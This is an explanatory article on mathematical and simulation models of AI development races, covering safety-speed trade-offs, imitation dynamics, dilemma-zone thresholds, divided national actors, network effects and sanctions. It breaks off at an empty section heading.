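# Simulating AI races when developers and states are internally divided

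## Race simulations and the assumption of a single decision-maker

In models of AI races, two or more developers or states compete to be first to reach some very valuable level of artificial intelligence, and each can go faster by taking less care. The goal differs from model to model. It may be supremacy in one commercial field, artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do a wide range of mental work about as well as people can), or artificial superintelligence (ASI, a system far better than people at nearly all of it). The dilemma is much the same in each case, because a developer that slows down to test its systems may lose to a rival that does not.

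In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, publicly called for slower growth in AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from that episode in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and identify an obstacle to slowing down, which is that each firm may reason that a rival will press ahead if it does.

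Researchers study AI races with small mathematical games and computer simulations. Most of these treat a developer, or a whole country, as if it were one person with one set of preferences. But companies have boards, investors and research teams that disagree, and states have ministries, parties and elections.

### Why safety costs speed

Modellers assume a trade-off between care and speed, but they represent it in different ways. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into a fixed number of development steps and gives each player two moves, Safe and Unsafe. Safe means complying with precautions and getting ethical approval, which takes time and effort, so a Safe player's payoff is reduced every round and it advances at speed 1. An Unsafe player avoids this reduction and advances faster, at speed 1.5 in the main examples, but risks a setback that wipes out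 its gains. At these speeds, a Safe player needs 100 rounds to complete 100 steps, while an Unsafe player needs about 67.

Other models represent the trade-off between safety and speed in different ways. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm splits scarce resources between the two, so putting more into one leaves less for the other. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer gains safety by delaying release. Longer research makes the finished system more likely to be safe, but with diminishing returns, and the chance approaches certainty only as the delay grows without limit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls safety "a tax on capability". A state in its model either pauses, with no risk of catastrophe if it wins, or races, with a 15% risk. Fudenberg and Koh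 go furthest, since their firms cannot put resources into safety at all. A safety threshold rises at a steady pace whatever the firms do, and a firm can be careful only by holding back until the threshold catches up.

The choice between these versions affects the policy advice. In a model where safety comes only from waiting, extra money cannot buy more of it. If firms can pay for safety, extra money might help, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it does when few firms compete. Beyond a critical number of firms, extra resources raise the risk instead. UChicago Harris (2026), in a plain-language account of the same work, reports the recommendation to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

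One can also doubt the trade-off between safety and speed. A developer known for being careful may win customers, in which case some safety work would pay for itself. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a research programme for societies in which people and AI systems interact, lists the neglect of users' trust among the gaps in existing race models. The results are therefore best read as applying only to precautions that do slow development, which surely include many safety measures but not all of them.

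### Players, payoffs and populations

A *payoff* is the number a modeller assigns to an outcome for a given player. For example, a developer might get 1 for winning the race safely and 0 for a disaster. A *strategy* is a complete rule for choosing moves, such as "play Safe in the first round, then copy whatever the rival did last". The modeller can then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria using algebra, without simulation.

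In an *evolutionary game model*, players imitate others who are doing better instead of calculating their best strategy, so strategies that earn more spread through the population. For example, a simulation might start with 100 developers, half of which always play Safe. One developer at a time compares its earnings with another's and probably switches to the other's strategy if the other earns more. The modeller then observes whether Safe dies out.

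An *agent-based model* is a computer simulation in which many separate agents follow stated rules and the modeller observes the overall outcome instead of assuming it. Fifty simulated laboratories, each with the rule "skip the safety test when two steps behind the leader", might skip nearly every test or hardly any, and the modeller finds out by running the simulation. Agent-based models overlap with evolutionary models, but some evolutionary models are small enough to solve without a simulation. Han and colleagues, for example, calculate directly how much time their population spends in each state. Agent-based models are clumsier, but they make it easier to put agents inside other agents.

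A *unitary actor* is a developer or state that the modeller treats as one decision-maker with one set of preferences, as in "Beijing would rather race than come second". A *divided actor* consists of several parties whose disagreement affects what the actor does, such as a company whose safety team can delay a launch that the sales division wants.

### Why anyone simulates a race

Han and colleagues justified modelling the AI race in 2019 by the lack of data. They invoked the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is well developed and widely adopted. Nobody can run the AI race twice, once with a safety rule and once without. A model can show what would happen under stated conditions, such as a short race or a high risk of setbacks, and what a regulation would do in each case. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) still describe the direct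 empirical evidence as limited in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which reports an experiment where pairs of people played a race game, each for themselves.

This is a good argument for modelling, but the missing data would also have been the check on the models. The speed advantage of 1.5 is an illustrative value that nobody measured. Roussel and colleagues can support their 15% with surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51.4% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad, but such surveys record opinions. A race model's conclusions are therefore conditional on its assumptions, which need as much scrutiny as the conclusions.

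### The first race model

Formal work on the subject goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford technical report published in *AI & Society* in 2016. It models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI turns out well with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

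Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the reduction divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times the enmity *e*. But the team already had a one in *n* chance of winning, and those wins are now slightly more likely to end in disaster. The two effects balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), with *s* capped at 1, which is full safety. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams settle on a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%, while five teams settle on one fifth, which raises the chance to 80%. If enmity between two teams falls to one half, they take full precautions.

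Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that information increases the risk of disaster. When the two fully hostile teams can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds.

Each team in this model has one capability, one safety level and one attitude to its rivals. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge, and under the formula, merging five teams into two cuts the risk from 80% to 50%. But this assumes that each merged team makes decisions as one. If the old teams keep competing for budget and credit under a shared name, *n* has fallen only nominally, and the model cannot predict how the risk changes.

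### States as single players

The assumption matters more when the players are countries. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against proposals for an American crash programme to build ASI. They are unusually explicit that they model states as rational actors that put survival first, a position international relations scholars call defensive realism.

On that basis they set up a game in which each state either cooperates, by holding back, or defects, by racing. Each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (These payoffs assume that the paper's table lists the column player's payoff first. Read in the usual order, the table makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does, which is not the game they describe.) This is a trust dilemma, in which each state does best to match what the other does. In a prisoner's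 dilemma, racing is the best choice whatever the other does. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. This fits Katzke and Futerman's view that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still work.

Yet one of the dangers the same paper lists would divide the state: ASI would give whoever controls it, perhaps a single company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. The game counts this as a loss to the state, though it might well be a gain for the people who would hold that power. If, for illustration, the project's leaders put the value of racing alone at 12 and the country as a whole put it at 2, the leaders would face a prisoner's dilemma while their country faced a trust dilemma, and the rival state would have to guess which of the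 two would decide.

The same problem arises with beliefs. In another of the paper's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, so it builds. If the defence ministry holds the 10% estimate but the science ministry's estimate is 30%, there is no single national belief to compare with the 20% until the modeller supplies an *aggregation rule*, which turns the views of several parties into one choice. The project goes ahead if the defence ministry decides alone, but stops if the science ministry has a veto. A simple average of the two estimates is 20%, which exactly ties with the estimated chance that China will build.

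Katzke and Futerman assume rational states because the advocates of racing do. Their argument against racing is an internal critique, so it still holds as a critique even if states are divided. But their positive claim, that cooperation is strategically sound, depends much more on the assumption.

Many other models also treat each competitor as a single decision-maker. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms and remark in a footnote that the results might also apply to the United States and China, an easy extension when a firm and a country are each represented as one player. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which they call "nested games". American parties compete for power on a four-year presidential cycle, and what helps them in the short run may harm the nation's long-term interest. There is a decent defence of the assumption, though. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions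 (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), a test of the diplomatic preferences of language models, describes treating the state as an actor as a "research bet" that lumps together bureaucracies, domestic pressures and individuals, and defends such simplifications as productive. Roussel and colleagues add that complications can make a model opaque and narrow its use.

### Dividing the actor

Modellers who want to relax the assumption have three main options. They can divide an actor into *factions* with their own preferences or beliefs and some influence over a joint choice, which then depends heavily on the aggregation rule. They can keep a single decision-maker but replace it from time to time, as elections and boardroom dismissals do, so that a rival cannot be sure a promise will outlast the leader who made it. Or they can split the actor into *sub-units* that compete independently, like two laboratories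 in one country, so that the country's behaviour results from the laboratories' separate choices rather than a joint one.

Each option adds settings for the modeller to choose, such as the weight of a faction, the length of a term in office, or how much one laboratory shares with another. If the modeller gives a safety-minded faction four fifths of the influence, the simulated state will tend to play Safe more often, but this result follows directly from the modeller's assumption. Each addition should therefore be judged by whether modellers can learn anything about races from it beyond what they assumed.

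In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, less enmity makes the race safer. This is very nearly an assumption, because enmity enters the payoffs as the reason to take risks. More information makes the race more dangerous, a result that is not visible in the assumptions and had to be calculated. The extra parts of a simulation of divided actors are justified only if they produce results like the one about information. One way to look for such results is to run the same simulation with the internal division switched off, as a *unitary baseline*, and see whether anything differs that a reader could not have predicted from the faction weights alone.

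## The basic race game: payoffs, imitation and thresholds

Han and colleagues model a race small enough to work through by hand. Each developer is a unitary actor, so the game can also serve as the baseline for versions with divided actors.

Two developers race towards a goal that takes *W* rounds of Safe work. In every round they share a benefit *b*, the income from intermediate products, and the first to reach the goal wins a much larger prize *B*. A Safe round costs *c*. An Unsafe player moves *s* times as fast as a Safe one but has a setback risk of *p_r*. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, *s* stood for safety instead. Others find out about Unsafe work in a given round with probability *p_fo*. In the main examples *b* is 4, *B* is 10,000, *c* is 1 and *s* is 1.5.

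The length of the race need not be fixed. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, treats *W* as the average number of rounds. After each round the race continues with some probability, and if that probability is 0.99, the average is 100 rounds.

### A single round

The developers divide *b* in proportion to their speeds. Without detection, a player's payoffs are:

| Own move | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
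|---|---|---|
| Safe | *b*/2 − *c* = 1 | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
| Unsafe | *sb*/(*s* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2 |

Unsafe gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player chooses. Fernández Domingos and Han, whose experiment uses the same four payoffs, classify the single round as a Deadlock game, because Unsafe is also better for the pair: two Unsafe players get 2 each, while two Safe players get only 1. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players would be better off if both chose Safe. So without detection, the setback risk is the only reason in the model to want Safe development.

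When an Unsafe player gets caught, customers do not use its product that round, so it earns nothing and an uncaught rival takes all of *b*. If *p_fo* is 0.5, an Unsafe player facing a Safe one expects 1.2, compared with 2.4 without detection, while the Safe one expects 1.8 instead of 0.6. Two Unsafe players expect 1.5 each, because in a quarter of rounds both get caught and nobody earns *b*. A caught player still keeps its place in the race and can win the whole prize.

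### A whole race

Each player follows one of three strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change their move. Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and then copies the rival's previous move, like tit-for-tat in studies of cooperation.

Han and colleagues average each player's payoff over the rounds of the race. Two Always Safe players finish together after *W* rounds and split the prize, which adds *B*/(2*W*) per round to each one's payoff. An Always Unsafe player needs only *W*/*s* rounds, so a prize that it wins alone is worth *sB*/*W* per round, as *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) explains for the same game. Multiplying an Unsafe player's total by 1 − *p_r* allows for the setback. In the short race, with *W* = 100, a setback risk of 0.6 and no detection, the average payoffs per round are:

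| Own strategy | Rival is Always Safe | Rival is Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 50 + 1 = 51 | 0.6 |
| Always Unsafe | 0.4 × (150 + 2.4) = 61.0 | 0.4 × (75 + 2) = 30.8 |

The prize now far outweighs the other payoffs, and the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. Unsafe is still the better reply to either strategy, but two Unsafe players get 30.8 each, less than the 51 each they would get if both played Safe.

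Conditionally Safe earns the same as Always Safe when its rival plays Safe. Against an Always Unsafe rival, it falls half a step behind in the first round, never catches up, and loses the prize. It then earns about 2 per round, compared with 0.6 for Always Safe, but this difference is trivial next to a prize worth 150 per round. Han and colleagues get much the same results for the short race without this strategy.

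### How strategies spread

The population in the examples has 100 developers. When one of them, A, with an average payoff of *f_A*, compares itself with another, B, which earns *f_B*, it adopts B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(*f_B* − *f_A*))).

The *selection strength* β sets how much the difference in payoffs matters. If β is zero, the probability of copying is one half whatever the two earn. With β = 0.1, the value in most of the examples, A copies a B that earns 10 more with a probability of 73%, but also copies a B that earns 10 less with a probability of 27%. As β grows, the probability of copying a worse strategy falls towards zero. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the payoffs. If B earns only 1 more instead of 10, the same β of 0.1 gives a 52% probability that A copies B.

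Now suppose that one developer in a uniform population switches to something new. The *fixation probability* is the chance that its strategy eventually spreads to everyone. In a population of *Z* it equals

1 / (1 + Σ Π *T*⁻(*j*)/*T*⁺(*j*)),

where *T*⁺(*j*) and *T*⁻(*j*) are the chances that the number of players with the new strategy goes up or down by one when *j* of them have it. The product runs from *j* = 1 to *i*, and the sum covers every *i* from 1 to *Z* − 1. Under the copying rule each ratio *T*⁻/*T*⁺ comes to exp(−β × lead), where the lead is how much more the new strategy earns than the old one at that point. If it never earns more or less, every ratio is 1 and the fixation probability is 1/*Z*, or 1% in a population of 100.

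In the short race above, the first Unsafe developer among 99 Safe ones earns 61.0 while they average 50.5. Its lead grows as others switch to Unsafe, and the sum gives a fixation probability, the chance that its strategy takes over, of 65%. One Safe developer among 99 Unsafe ones earns 0.6 while they average 31, and its fixation probability is below 10⁻⁸⁰.

New strategies enter the population through mutation, when a player switches to a random strategy instead of copying another player. The *mutation rate* μ is how often this happens. Han and colleagues assume that μ is so small that each new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. All players therefore use the same strategy nearly all the time, and the model reduces to jumps between these uniform states. The *stationary distribution* is the share of time the population spends in each state in the long run. If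 the only strategies are Always Safe and Always Unsafe, the Unsafe share is ρ_U/(ρ_U + ρ_S), where ρ_U is the fixation probability of an Unsafe newcomer and ρ_S that of a Safe one. In the example, the Unsafe share is practically 100%.

If mutation is frequent, several strategies coexist and the shortcut fails, so the modeller has to track every possible mix of strategies. A population of 100 with four strategies has 176,851 possible mixes. Fernández Domingos and Han use a noticeable mutation rate, 2% in their reference case, and fit β and μ to the behaviour of participants in their experiment.

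### Deriving the two thresholds

In a short race the prize is so large that the round payoffs can be dropped, and the conditions for Safe become simple. A wholly Safe population earns more than a wholly Unsafe one when

*B*/(2*W*) > (1 − *p_r*) × *sB*/(2*W*).

*B* and *W* cancel, which leaves *p_r* > 1 − 1/*s*. With *s* = 1.5, the threshold is 0.33. Below it, developers gain more from the extra speed than they lose from setbacks.

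The condition for imitation to favour Safe is stricter. The test is whether a Safe newcomer is more likely to take over an Unsafe population than the reverse. A strategy that takes over starts with one follower and ends with all of them, so it meets every mix of opponents on the way, and averaged over the whole passage about half of them are Safe. What matters is therefore the sum of a strategy's payoffs against the two kinds of opponent. Safe gets half a prize against Safe and nothing against Unsafe. Unsafe gets a whole prize against Safe and half a prize against Unsafe, at *s* times the rate, if it escapes the setback. Safe comes out ahead when

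*B*/(2*W*) > (1 − *p_r*) × 3*sB*/(2*W*),

or *p_r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 0.78 with *s* = 1.5. The 3 in the formula counts the Unsafe player's three half-prizes.

A single player who calculates its expected payoff but has no idea what its rival will do also chooses Unsafe. If it thinks its rival is equally likely to play Safe or Unsafe, then at a setback risk of 0.6 it expects (51 + 0.6)/2 = 25.8 from Safe and (61.0 + 30.8)/2 = 45.9 from Unsafe. Game theorists call the strategy with the higher expected payoff in this comparison *risk-dominant*. In a large population, imitation favors a strategy under the same condition for any positive β, so developers who only imitate end up making the same choice as this player.

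The two thresholds divide the possible setback risks into three zones. Above 0.78 is what Han and colleagues call the compliance zone, where Safe is jointly better and imitation leads the players to it. Below 0.33 is the innovation zone, where Unsafe is jointly better and imitation leads the players to that instead. The *dilemma zone* lies between them and includes the example of 0.6. In this zone the players would jointly do better with Safe, but imitation leads them to Unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation to enforce safety is worth having only in the dilemma zone, since it would change nothing in the compliance zone and would lower the developers' payoffs in the innovation zone.

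β does not move these boundaries, but it decides how sharp they are. With only the two unconditional strategies and β = 0.1, the population goes from 99% Unsafe to 99% Safe as the setback risk rises by less than one percentage point around 0.78. If β is 0.001, the change is gradual, and at a risk of 0.6 the population is still Safe about 12% of the time.

The dilemma zone also contains two games. While *p_r* is below 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 0.67, a player facing a Safe rival does better by choosing Unsafe, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.67 and 0.78, Safe is the best reply to Safe, and the race is a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman see between states. At a risk of 0.7, for example, a player should choose Safe if it is at least 81% sure that its rival will. Credible assurances could be enough to keep such a race safe, whereas below 0.67 someone has to change the payoffs.

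Han and colleagues' method does not show this difference, because the stationary distribution is nearly all Unsafe in both cases. At a risk of 0.7, a lone Unsafe developer in a Safe population earns less than its neighbours, and Unsafe earns more than Safe only once about 18 of the 100 developers have adopted it. A lone Unsafe developer's strategy takes over in roughly one attempt in a thousand. The population still ends up Unsafe in the long run because a lone Safe developer's strategy is vastly less likely to take over an Unsafe population. But this long run consists of a great many races, with developers copying each other in between, and the race to a particular kind of AI may happen only once. In that case, the strategies developers start with are surely more relevant than the long-run distribution.

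### When the race is long

If *W* is 1,000,000 and the other numbers stay the same, the prize is spread over so many rounds that it is worth only 0.01 per round, which is negligible next to the benefit *b* of 4. Speed no longer affects which choice is jointly better, because two equally fast players split the market evenly at any speed. The round payoff is 1 for two Safe players and 2 for two Unsafe players, so without detection, Safe is jointly better when the setback risk exceeds 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

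Detection now matters a great deal. With a detection probability of 0.5 and a setback risk of 0.2, a Safe player earns about 1 against a Safe rival and 1.8 against an Unsafe one, while an Unsafe player earns 0.96 against a Safe rival and 1.2 against an Unsafe one. Safe is the better reply in both cases, and imitation favours it. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, but with the two moves reversed, because each player does better by choosing Safe even though both would earn more if both chose Unsafe.

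A regulator should enforce safety in the short race's dilemma zone, but Han and colleagues conclude that some conditions in the long race's dilemma zone call for promoting risk-taking to raise welfare, for example by monitoring less. Writing for a general audience, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) are more cautious. They say that regulators should find out how long each AI race is likely to last, and that the races due to end soonest will be the most important to regulate.

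The reversal comes from a transfer between rivals. In the example with detection, a Safe developer does well against an Unsafe one because the Unsafe one keeps getting caught and the Safe one takes over its customers. The payoffs don't count any effect on the customers, who might welcome the monitoring.

Without detection, the reversal has a different, weaker source. According to the formulas, Conditionally Safe wins out over Always Unsafe once the setback risk exceeds 0.25, although Unsafe remains jointly better up to 0.5. Against an Always Unsafe player, a Conditionally Safe player plays Safe once and Unsafe for the rest of the race. Han and colleagues state that setback risk grows with the share of Unsafe rounds, yet in their payoff matrix the Conditionally Safe player bears none. At a setback risk of 0.4 it earns 2 per round, while its rival, which behaves identically from the second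 round on, earns 1.2. If both bore the risk, the threshold for Conditionally Safe would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, closing the gap between the two thresholds. (Han and colleagues derive the same condition for a setback that fully hits both players.) This part of the reversal is therefore an *artefact*, meaning that an incidental modelling choice, rather than the mechanism under study, produces it. The omission is harmless in the short race, where round payoffs hardly count.

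### Assumptions behind the thresholds

The short race's dilemma zone exists because any lead, however small, wins the whole prize. Suppose instead that the race ends when the first player finishes and the two then divide the prize in proportion to speed, 60 to 40, so that Safe gets a share even against Unsafe. Repeating the 50:50 comparison with these shares gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*s*, the same as for the joint outcome. The dilemma zone disappears, and a setback risk of 0.6 would not require regulation. Which version is more realistic depends on the market. A patent may go to one firm, but several firms sell competing AI models at the same time.

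Awarding the whole prize for any lead also causes trouble when the setback risk is linear in the share of Unsafe rounds, because a few Unsafe rounds can then win the race at little risk. In a race of 100 steps, a developer that plays Unsafe twice and Safe 97 times finishes in 99 rounds, one round ahead of an Always Safe rival. It wins the entire prize, and even at a *p_r* of 0.9, deep in the compliance zone, its setback risk is 0.9 × 2/99, or under 2%. If it saves its two Unsafe rounds for the end, it also beats Conditionally Safe, which has no time left to respond. Players in Han and colleagues' model have no such strategy, so the compliance zone depends on the short menu of strategies. By contrast, if a single skipped test could lead to disaster, so that any Unsafe play carried the full 90% risk, playing Unsafe twice would be a bad bet.

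Fernández Domingos and Han encountered this problem when they added a fourth strategy, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival. Against an Always Safe player, it plays Unsafe once, gains half a step, and wins with almost no risk. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, it earns about 99, while a second Always Safe player would earn 59. With only the two unconditional strategies, everyone playing Always Safe is an equilibrium when the maximum risk is above 0.515. With all four strategies, it is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels in their experiment. At 90%, the remaining equilibrium is for everyone to play Conditionally Safe. Only winners and players who tie can suffer a setback in this version, so a player who stays half a step behind an Unsafe rival can play Unsafe nearly all the time at no risk. Oddly, that player earns more than the winner over nine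 rounds, 16.6 against an expected 11.8.

The innovation zone depends on how Han and colleagues count time. They measure payoffs per round, so a prize won in 67 rounds counts for one and a half times as much as the same prize won in 100. That is reasonable if the winner can go straight on to another race of similar value, but less so if the prize can be won only once. If payoffs are measured per completed race instead, two Unsafe players share the same prize as two Safe ones and sometimes lose it, so Safe is jointly better at almost any positive setback risk and the innovation zone practically disappears. The threshold for imitation also falls, from 0.78 to 0.67, but a setback risk of 0.6 remains in the dilemma zone. Fernández Domingos and Han's version gives a similar result. Playing Unsafe does not shorten their race, and Safe becomes jointly better at a maximum risk of only 0.13, which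 is above zero because of the cost of safety.

Detection does not reduce the prize, so monitoring has almost no effect in the short race. Even if an Unsafe player were caught in every round, its reward for beating a Safe one would fall only from 152.4 to 150 per round, before accounting for the setback. Han and colleagues found the same short-race results with a harsher penalty, in which a caught player loses its share of *b* for many later rounds. But a regulator could bar a caught developer from releasing the finished system. If one detection meant losing the prize, an Always Unsafe developer facing a detection probability of 0.5 would have practically no chance of going undetected for the 67 rounds it needs to finish. The finding that speed matters in short races and monitoring in long ones therefore holds only for weak penalties.

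"Social welfare" in this model is the developers' average payoff, which leaves out users and bystanders. This matters most in the innovation zone, where Han and colleagues warn that misplaced regulation would destroy welfare. At a setback risk of 0.2 without detection, two Unsafe developers in the short race earn 61.6 each per round, against 51 for two Safe ones. Over the 67 rounds of their race, the Unsafe pair together earn about 1,400 more and cause 0.4 setbacks on average. If each setback does outsiders more than about 3,500 in harm, roughly a third of the prize, the Safe race is better for developers and outsiders combined.

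## Which results survive when the race model is changed

In the basic game, developers race in pairs, any two can be paired, and a setback hurts only developers that took the risk. These assumptions don't fit a race between frontier laboratories very well, so it matters how much the dilemma zone depends on them.

### More players and shared setbacks

Suppose *N* developers compete for one prize, *B*, that is much larger than the round payoffs. If they all play Safe, each gets *B*/*N*. If they all play Unsafe, each gets the same share *s* times as fast, provided there is no setback. *N* cancels when the two outcomes are compared, so Safe is still better for the group when the setback risk is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 0.33 at the usual speed of 1.5.

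The threshold for imitation does move. While one strategy replaces the other, a player meets every possible number of Safe rivals, from none to *N* − 1, about equally often. A Safe player gets part of the prize only if all its rivals are Safe too. An Unsafe player always gets part of it, because it shares only with other Unsafe players, and so receives the whole prize, a half, a third and so on. Imitation therefore favours Safe when

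1/*N* > (1 − *p_r*) × *s* × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*N*).

This gives the familiar threshold of 0.78 for two players, but 0.88 for three and 0.94 for five, so adding players raises the upper limit of the dilemma zone.

The growth depends on the winner taking the whole prize. Dividing the prize in proportion to speed removes the dilemma zone for any number of players, as it did for two.

A setback could also wipe out every player's gains, including those of careful players. The table combines the two changes, assuming that players never change their move during a race and that any race with an Unsafe player has a single chance *p_r* of ending in a setback.

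| How players divide the prize | Whose gains a setback destroys | Dilemma zone, two players | Dilemma zone, five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | Unsafe players' | 0.33–0.78 | 0.33–0.94 |
| Winner takes all | Everyone's | 0.33–0.78 | 0.33–0.94 |
| In proportion to speed | Unsafe players' | None | None |
| In proportion to speed | Everyone's | 0.33–0.52 | 0.33–0.74 |

Sharing the setback makes no difference when the winner takes all, because a Safe player that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose. When players divide the prize, a Safe player's share depends on whether its careless rivals cause a setback, and this alone is enough to create a dilemma.

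Players might lose more than their winnings in a real catastrophe. In a winner-takes-all race between two players, if each also loses an amount equal to the whole prize in a catastrophe, the dilemma zone runs from 0.11 to 0.47. If only Unsafe players bear this extra loss, the zone ends at 0.33. A larger loss makes players more careful, but the effect is weaker when careful players also bear it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes a stronger claim, that a shared catastrophe cancels out of the conditions that determine when each side moves. The loss also cancels in the basic game when the rival is certain to play Unsafe. The player then faces the same loss whichever move it makes, so the size of the loss cannot affect its choice. The loss does affect its choice when the rival plays Safe, because then only the player's own move can cause it. The argument is therefore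 much weaker for a player who thinks its rival might play Safe. It gets stronger as more players join, because one Unsafe rival is enough to make the loss cancel.

### Unequal players on a network

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu and colleagues kept the two-player race but placed developers on a network, where each plays a separate race against every developer it is linked to.

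Each run on the larger networks starts with 1,000 developers in random positions, on average half Always Safe and half Always Unsafe. Every developer races all its neighbours and adds up its payoffs. The program then picks a developer and one of its neighbours at random and compares their totals. The rule from the basic game, with β at 1, determines whether the first copies the second. A thousand such steps make one generation, and after 10,000 generations the modellers record how many developers are Unsafe. They average 25 runs on each of ten networks so that the result doesn't depend on a single network or starting position.

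On a square grid, where every developer has four neighbours, the results hardly differ from those of the basic game. They change considerably on *scale-free* networks, in which most developers have a few links and a handful of hubs have very many. The modellers build such a network by adding developers one at a time and linking each to two existing ones, favouring those that already have many links. On these networks, Safe survives in the short race over a much wider range of setback risks. The effect is stronger if a developer's neighbours also tend to race each other. But part of the dilemma zone remains, especially where the setback risk is low.

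Hubs matter because their neighbours copy them, and a Safe hub then earns more than an Unsafe one. In the short race with a setback risk of 0.5, ignoring the round payoffs, two Safe players earn 50 each per round and two Unsafe players earn 37.5 each. When an Unsafe player meets a Safe one, the Unsafe player earns 75 and the Safe player earns nothing. A hub with 40 links, half of them to Safe neighbours, therefore earns 1,000 if it is Safe and 2,250 if it is Unsafe. A developer with two links can earn at most 150, so the developers around a hub copy it whichever strategy it has. After that, a Safe hub earns 40 × 50 = 2,000 and an Unsafe hub earns only 40 × 37.5 = 1,500, so an Unsafe hub that compares itself with a Safe hub of the same size will switch to Safe.

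A hub's success comes to depend on how well its strategy does against itself. The joint threshold of 0.33 is based on the same comparison, so hubs pull the population towards whichever strategy is jointly better. This also fits the long-race results, in which scale-free networks increase Unsafe play in the zone where the players would gain from more of it.

The mechanism requires hubs to earn high total payoffs. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's total by its number of links, the results were almost the same as in the basic game. In the example, the Safe hub then scores at most 50, while a small Unsafe developer with Safe neighbours scores 75 and has no reason to copy it. Adding up payoffs makes sense for a company that sells AI products in 40 markets and can win each of them, but much less sense for a race to AGI, which has one prize however many rivals a developer has.

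The same simulations include *zealots*, players that always choose Safe and never copy anyone. In the short race's dilemma zone, turning the best-connected developers into zealots sharply reduces Unsafe play, and adding less well-connected ones helps less. Without a network, zealots have hardly any effect even when they make up 10% of the population. The modellers conclude that a regulator could concentrate on a few influential developers.

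The most striking case is the long race, where one zealot in the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, is usually enough to make everyone Safe. The copying rule probably explains part of this. It has no mutation, so a population that becomes wholly Safe stays Safe, while the zealot prevents it from ever becoming wholly Unsafe. Chance copying is also common in the long race because the payoffs are so small. Letting developers occasionally try Unsafe again would be a simple test of how much the zealot contributes.

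### Sanctions and rewards

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) lets Safe players change their rivals' speed. A sanctioning player always plays Safe, and after a rival plays Unsafe, it gives up some of its own speed to slow that rival down, for instance by refusing to share research. A rewarding player gives up a similar amount of speed to speed up a Safe rival.

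Surprisingly, wasteful sanctions can work in this model. If both players lose one unit of speed, the sanctioner stops and the Unsafe player continues at 0.5. The Unsafe player still wins, but it needs about 198 rounds instead of 67, and the threshold at which imitation favours the sanctioner over the Unsafe player falls from 0.78 to 0.60. If both lose 1.5 units, neither finishes, and the threshold falls to 0.33.

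The first of these cases depends on measuring payoffs per round. A prize won in 198 rounds then counts for about a third as much as one won in 67. If payoffs are measured per completed race instead, the Unsafe player wins the same prize later, so a sanction that only delays it makes practically no difference. Sanctions that stop the Unsafe player, or slow it enough for the sanctioner to win, work under either measure.

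Efficient sanctions cause another problem, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. If a sanctioner gives up 0.1 units of speed to take 1 from its rival, it moves at 0.9 against 0.5 and wins the prize. Sanctioning then beats Unsafe play at every setback risk, including risks below 0.33, where the players would jointly do better playing Unsafe. Over-regulation is a loss only if the innovation zone is real, which again depends on how modellers count time and harm to outsiders.

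Rewards avoid over-regulation in these simulations. Rewarding players are always rare, because ordinary Safe players receive the extra speed without giving anything up to reward others. Rewarding players can still replace Unsafe players if the reward is large and giving it takes little from them, but ordinary Safe players then replace them, and Unsafe players eventually return. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when a technology's risk is still unknown and sanctions when the risk is clearly high. Han (2022) reports in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that sanctions can also avoid over-regulation if they apply only to developers who have voluntarily promised to be safe. Unsafe play still falls considerably in the dilemma zone, and developers in the innovation zone presumably decline to promise.

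### Media and users

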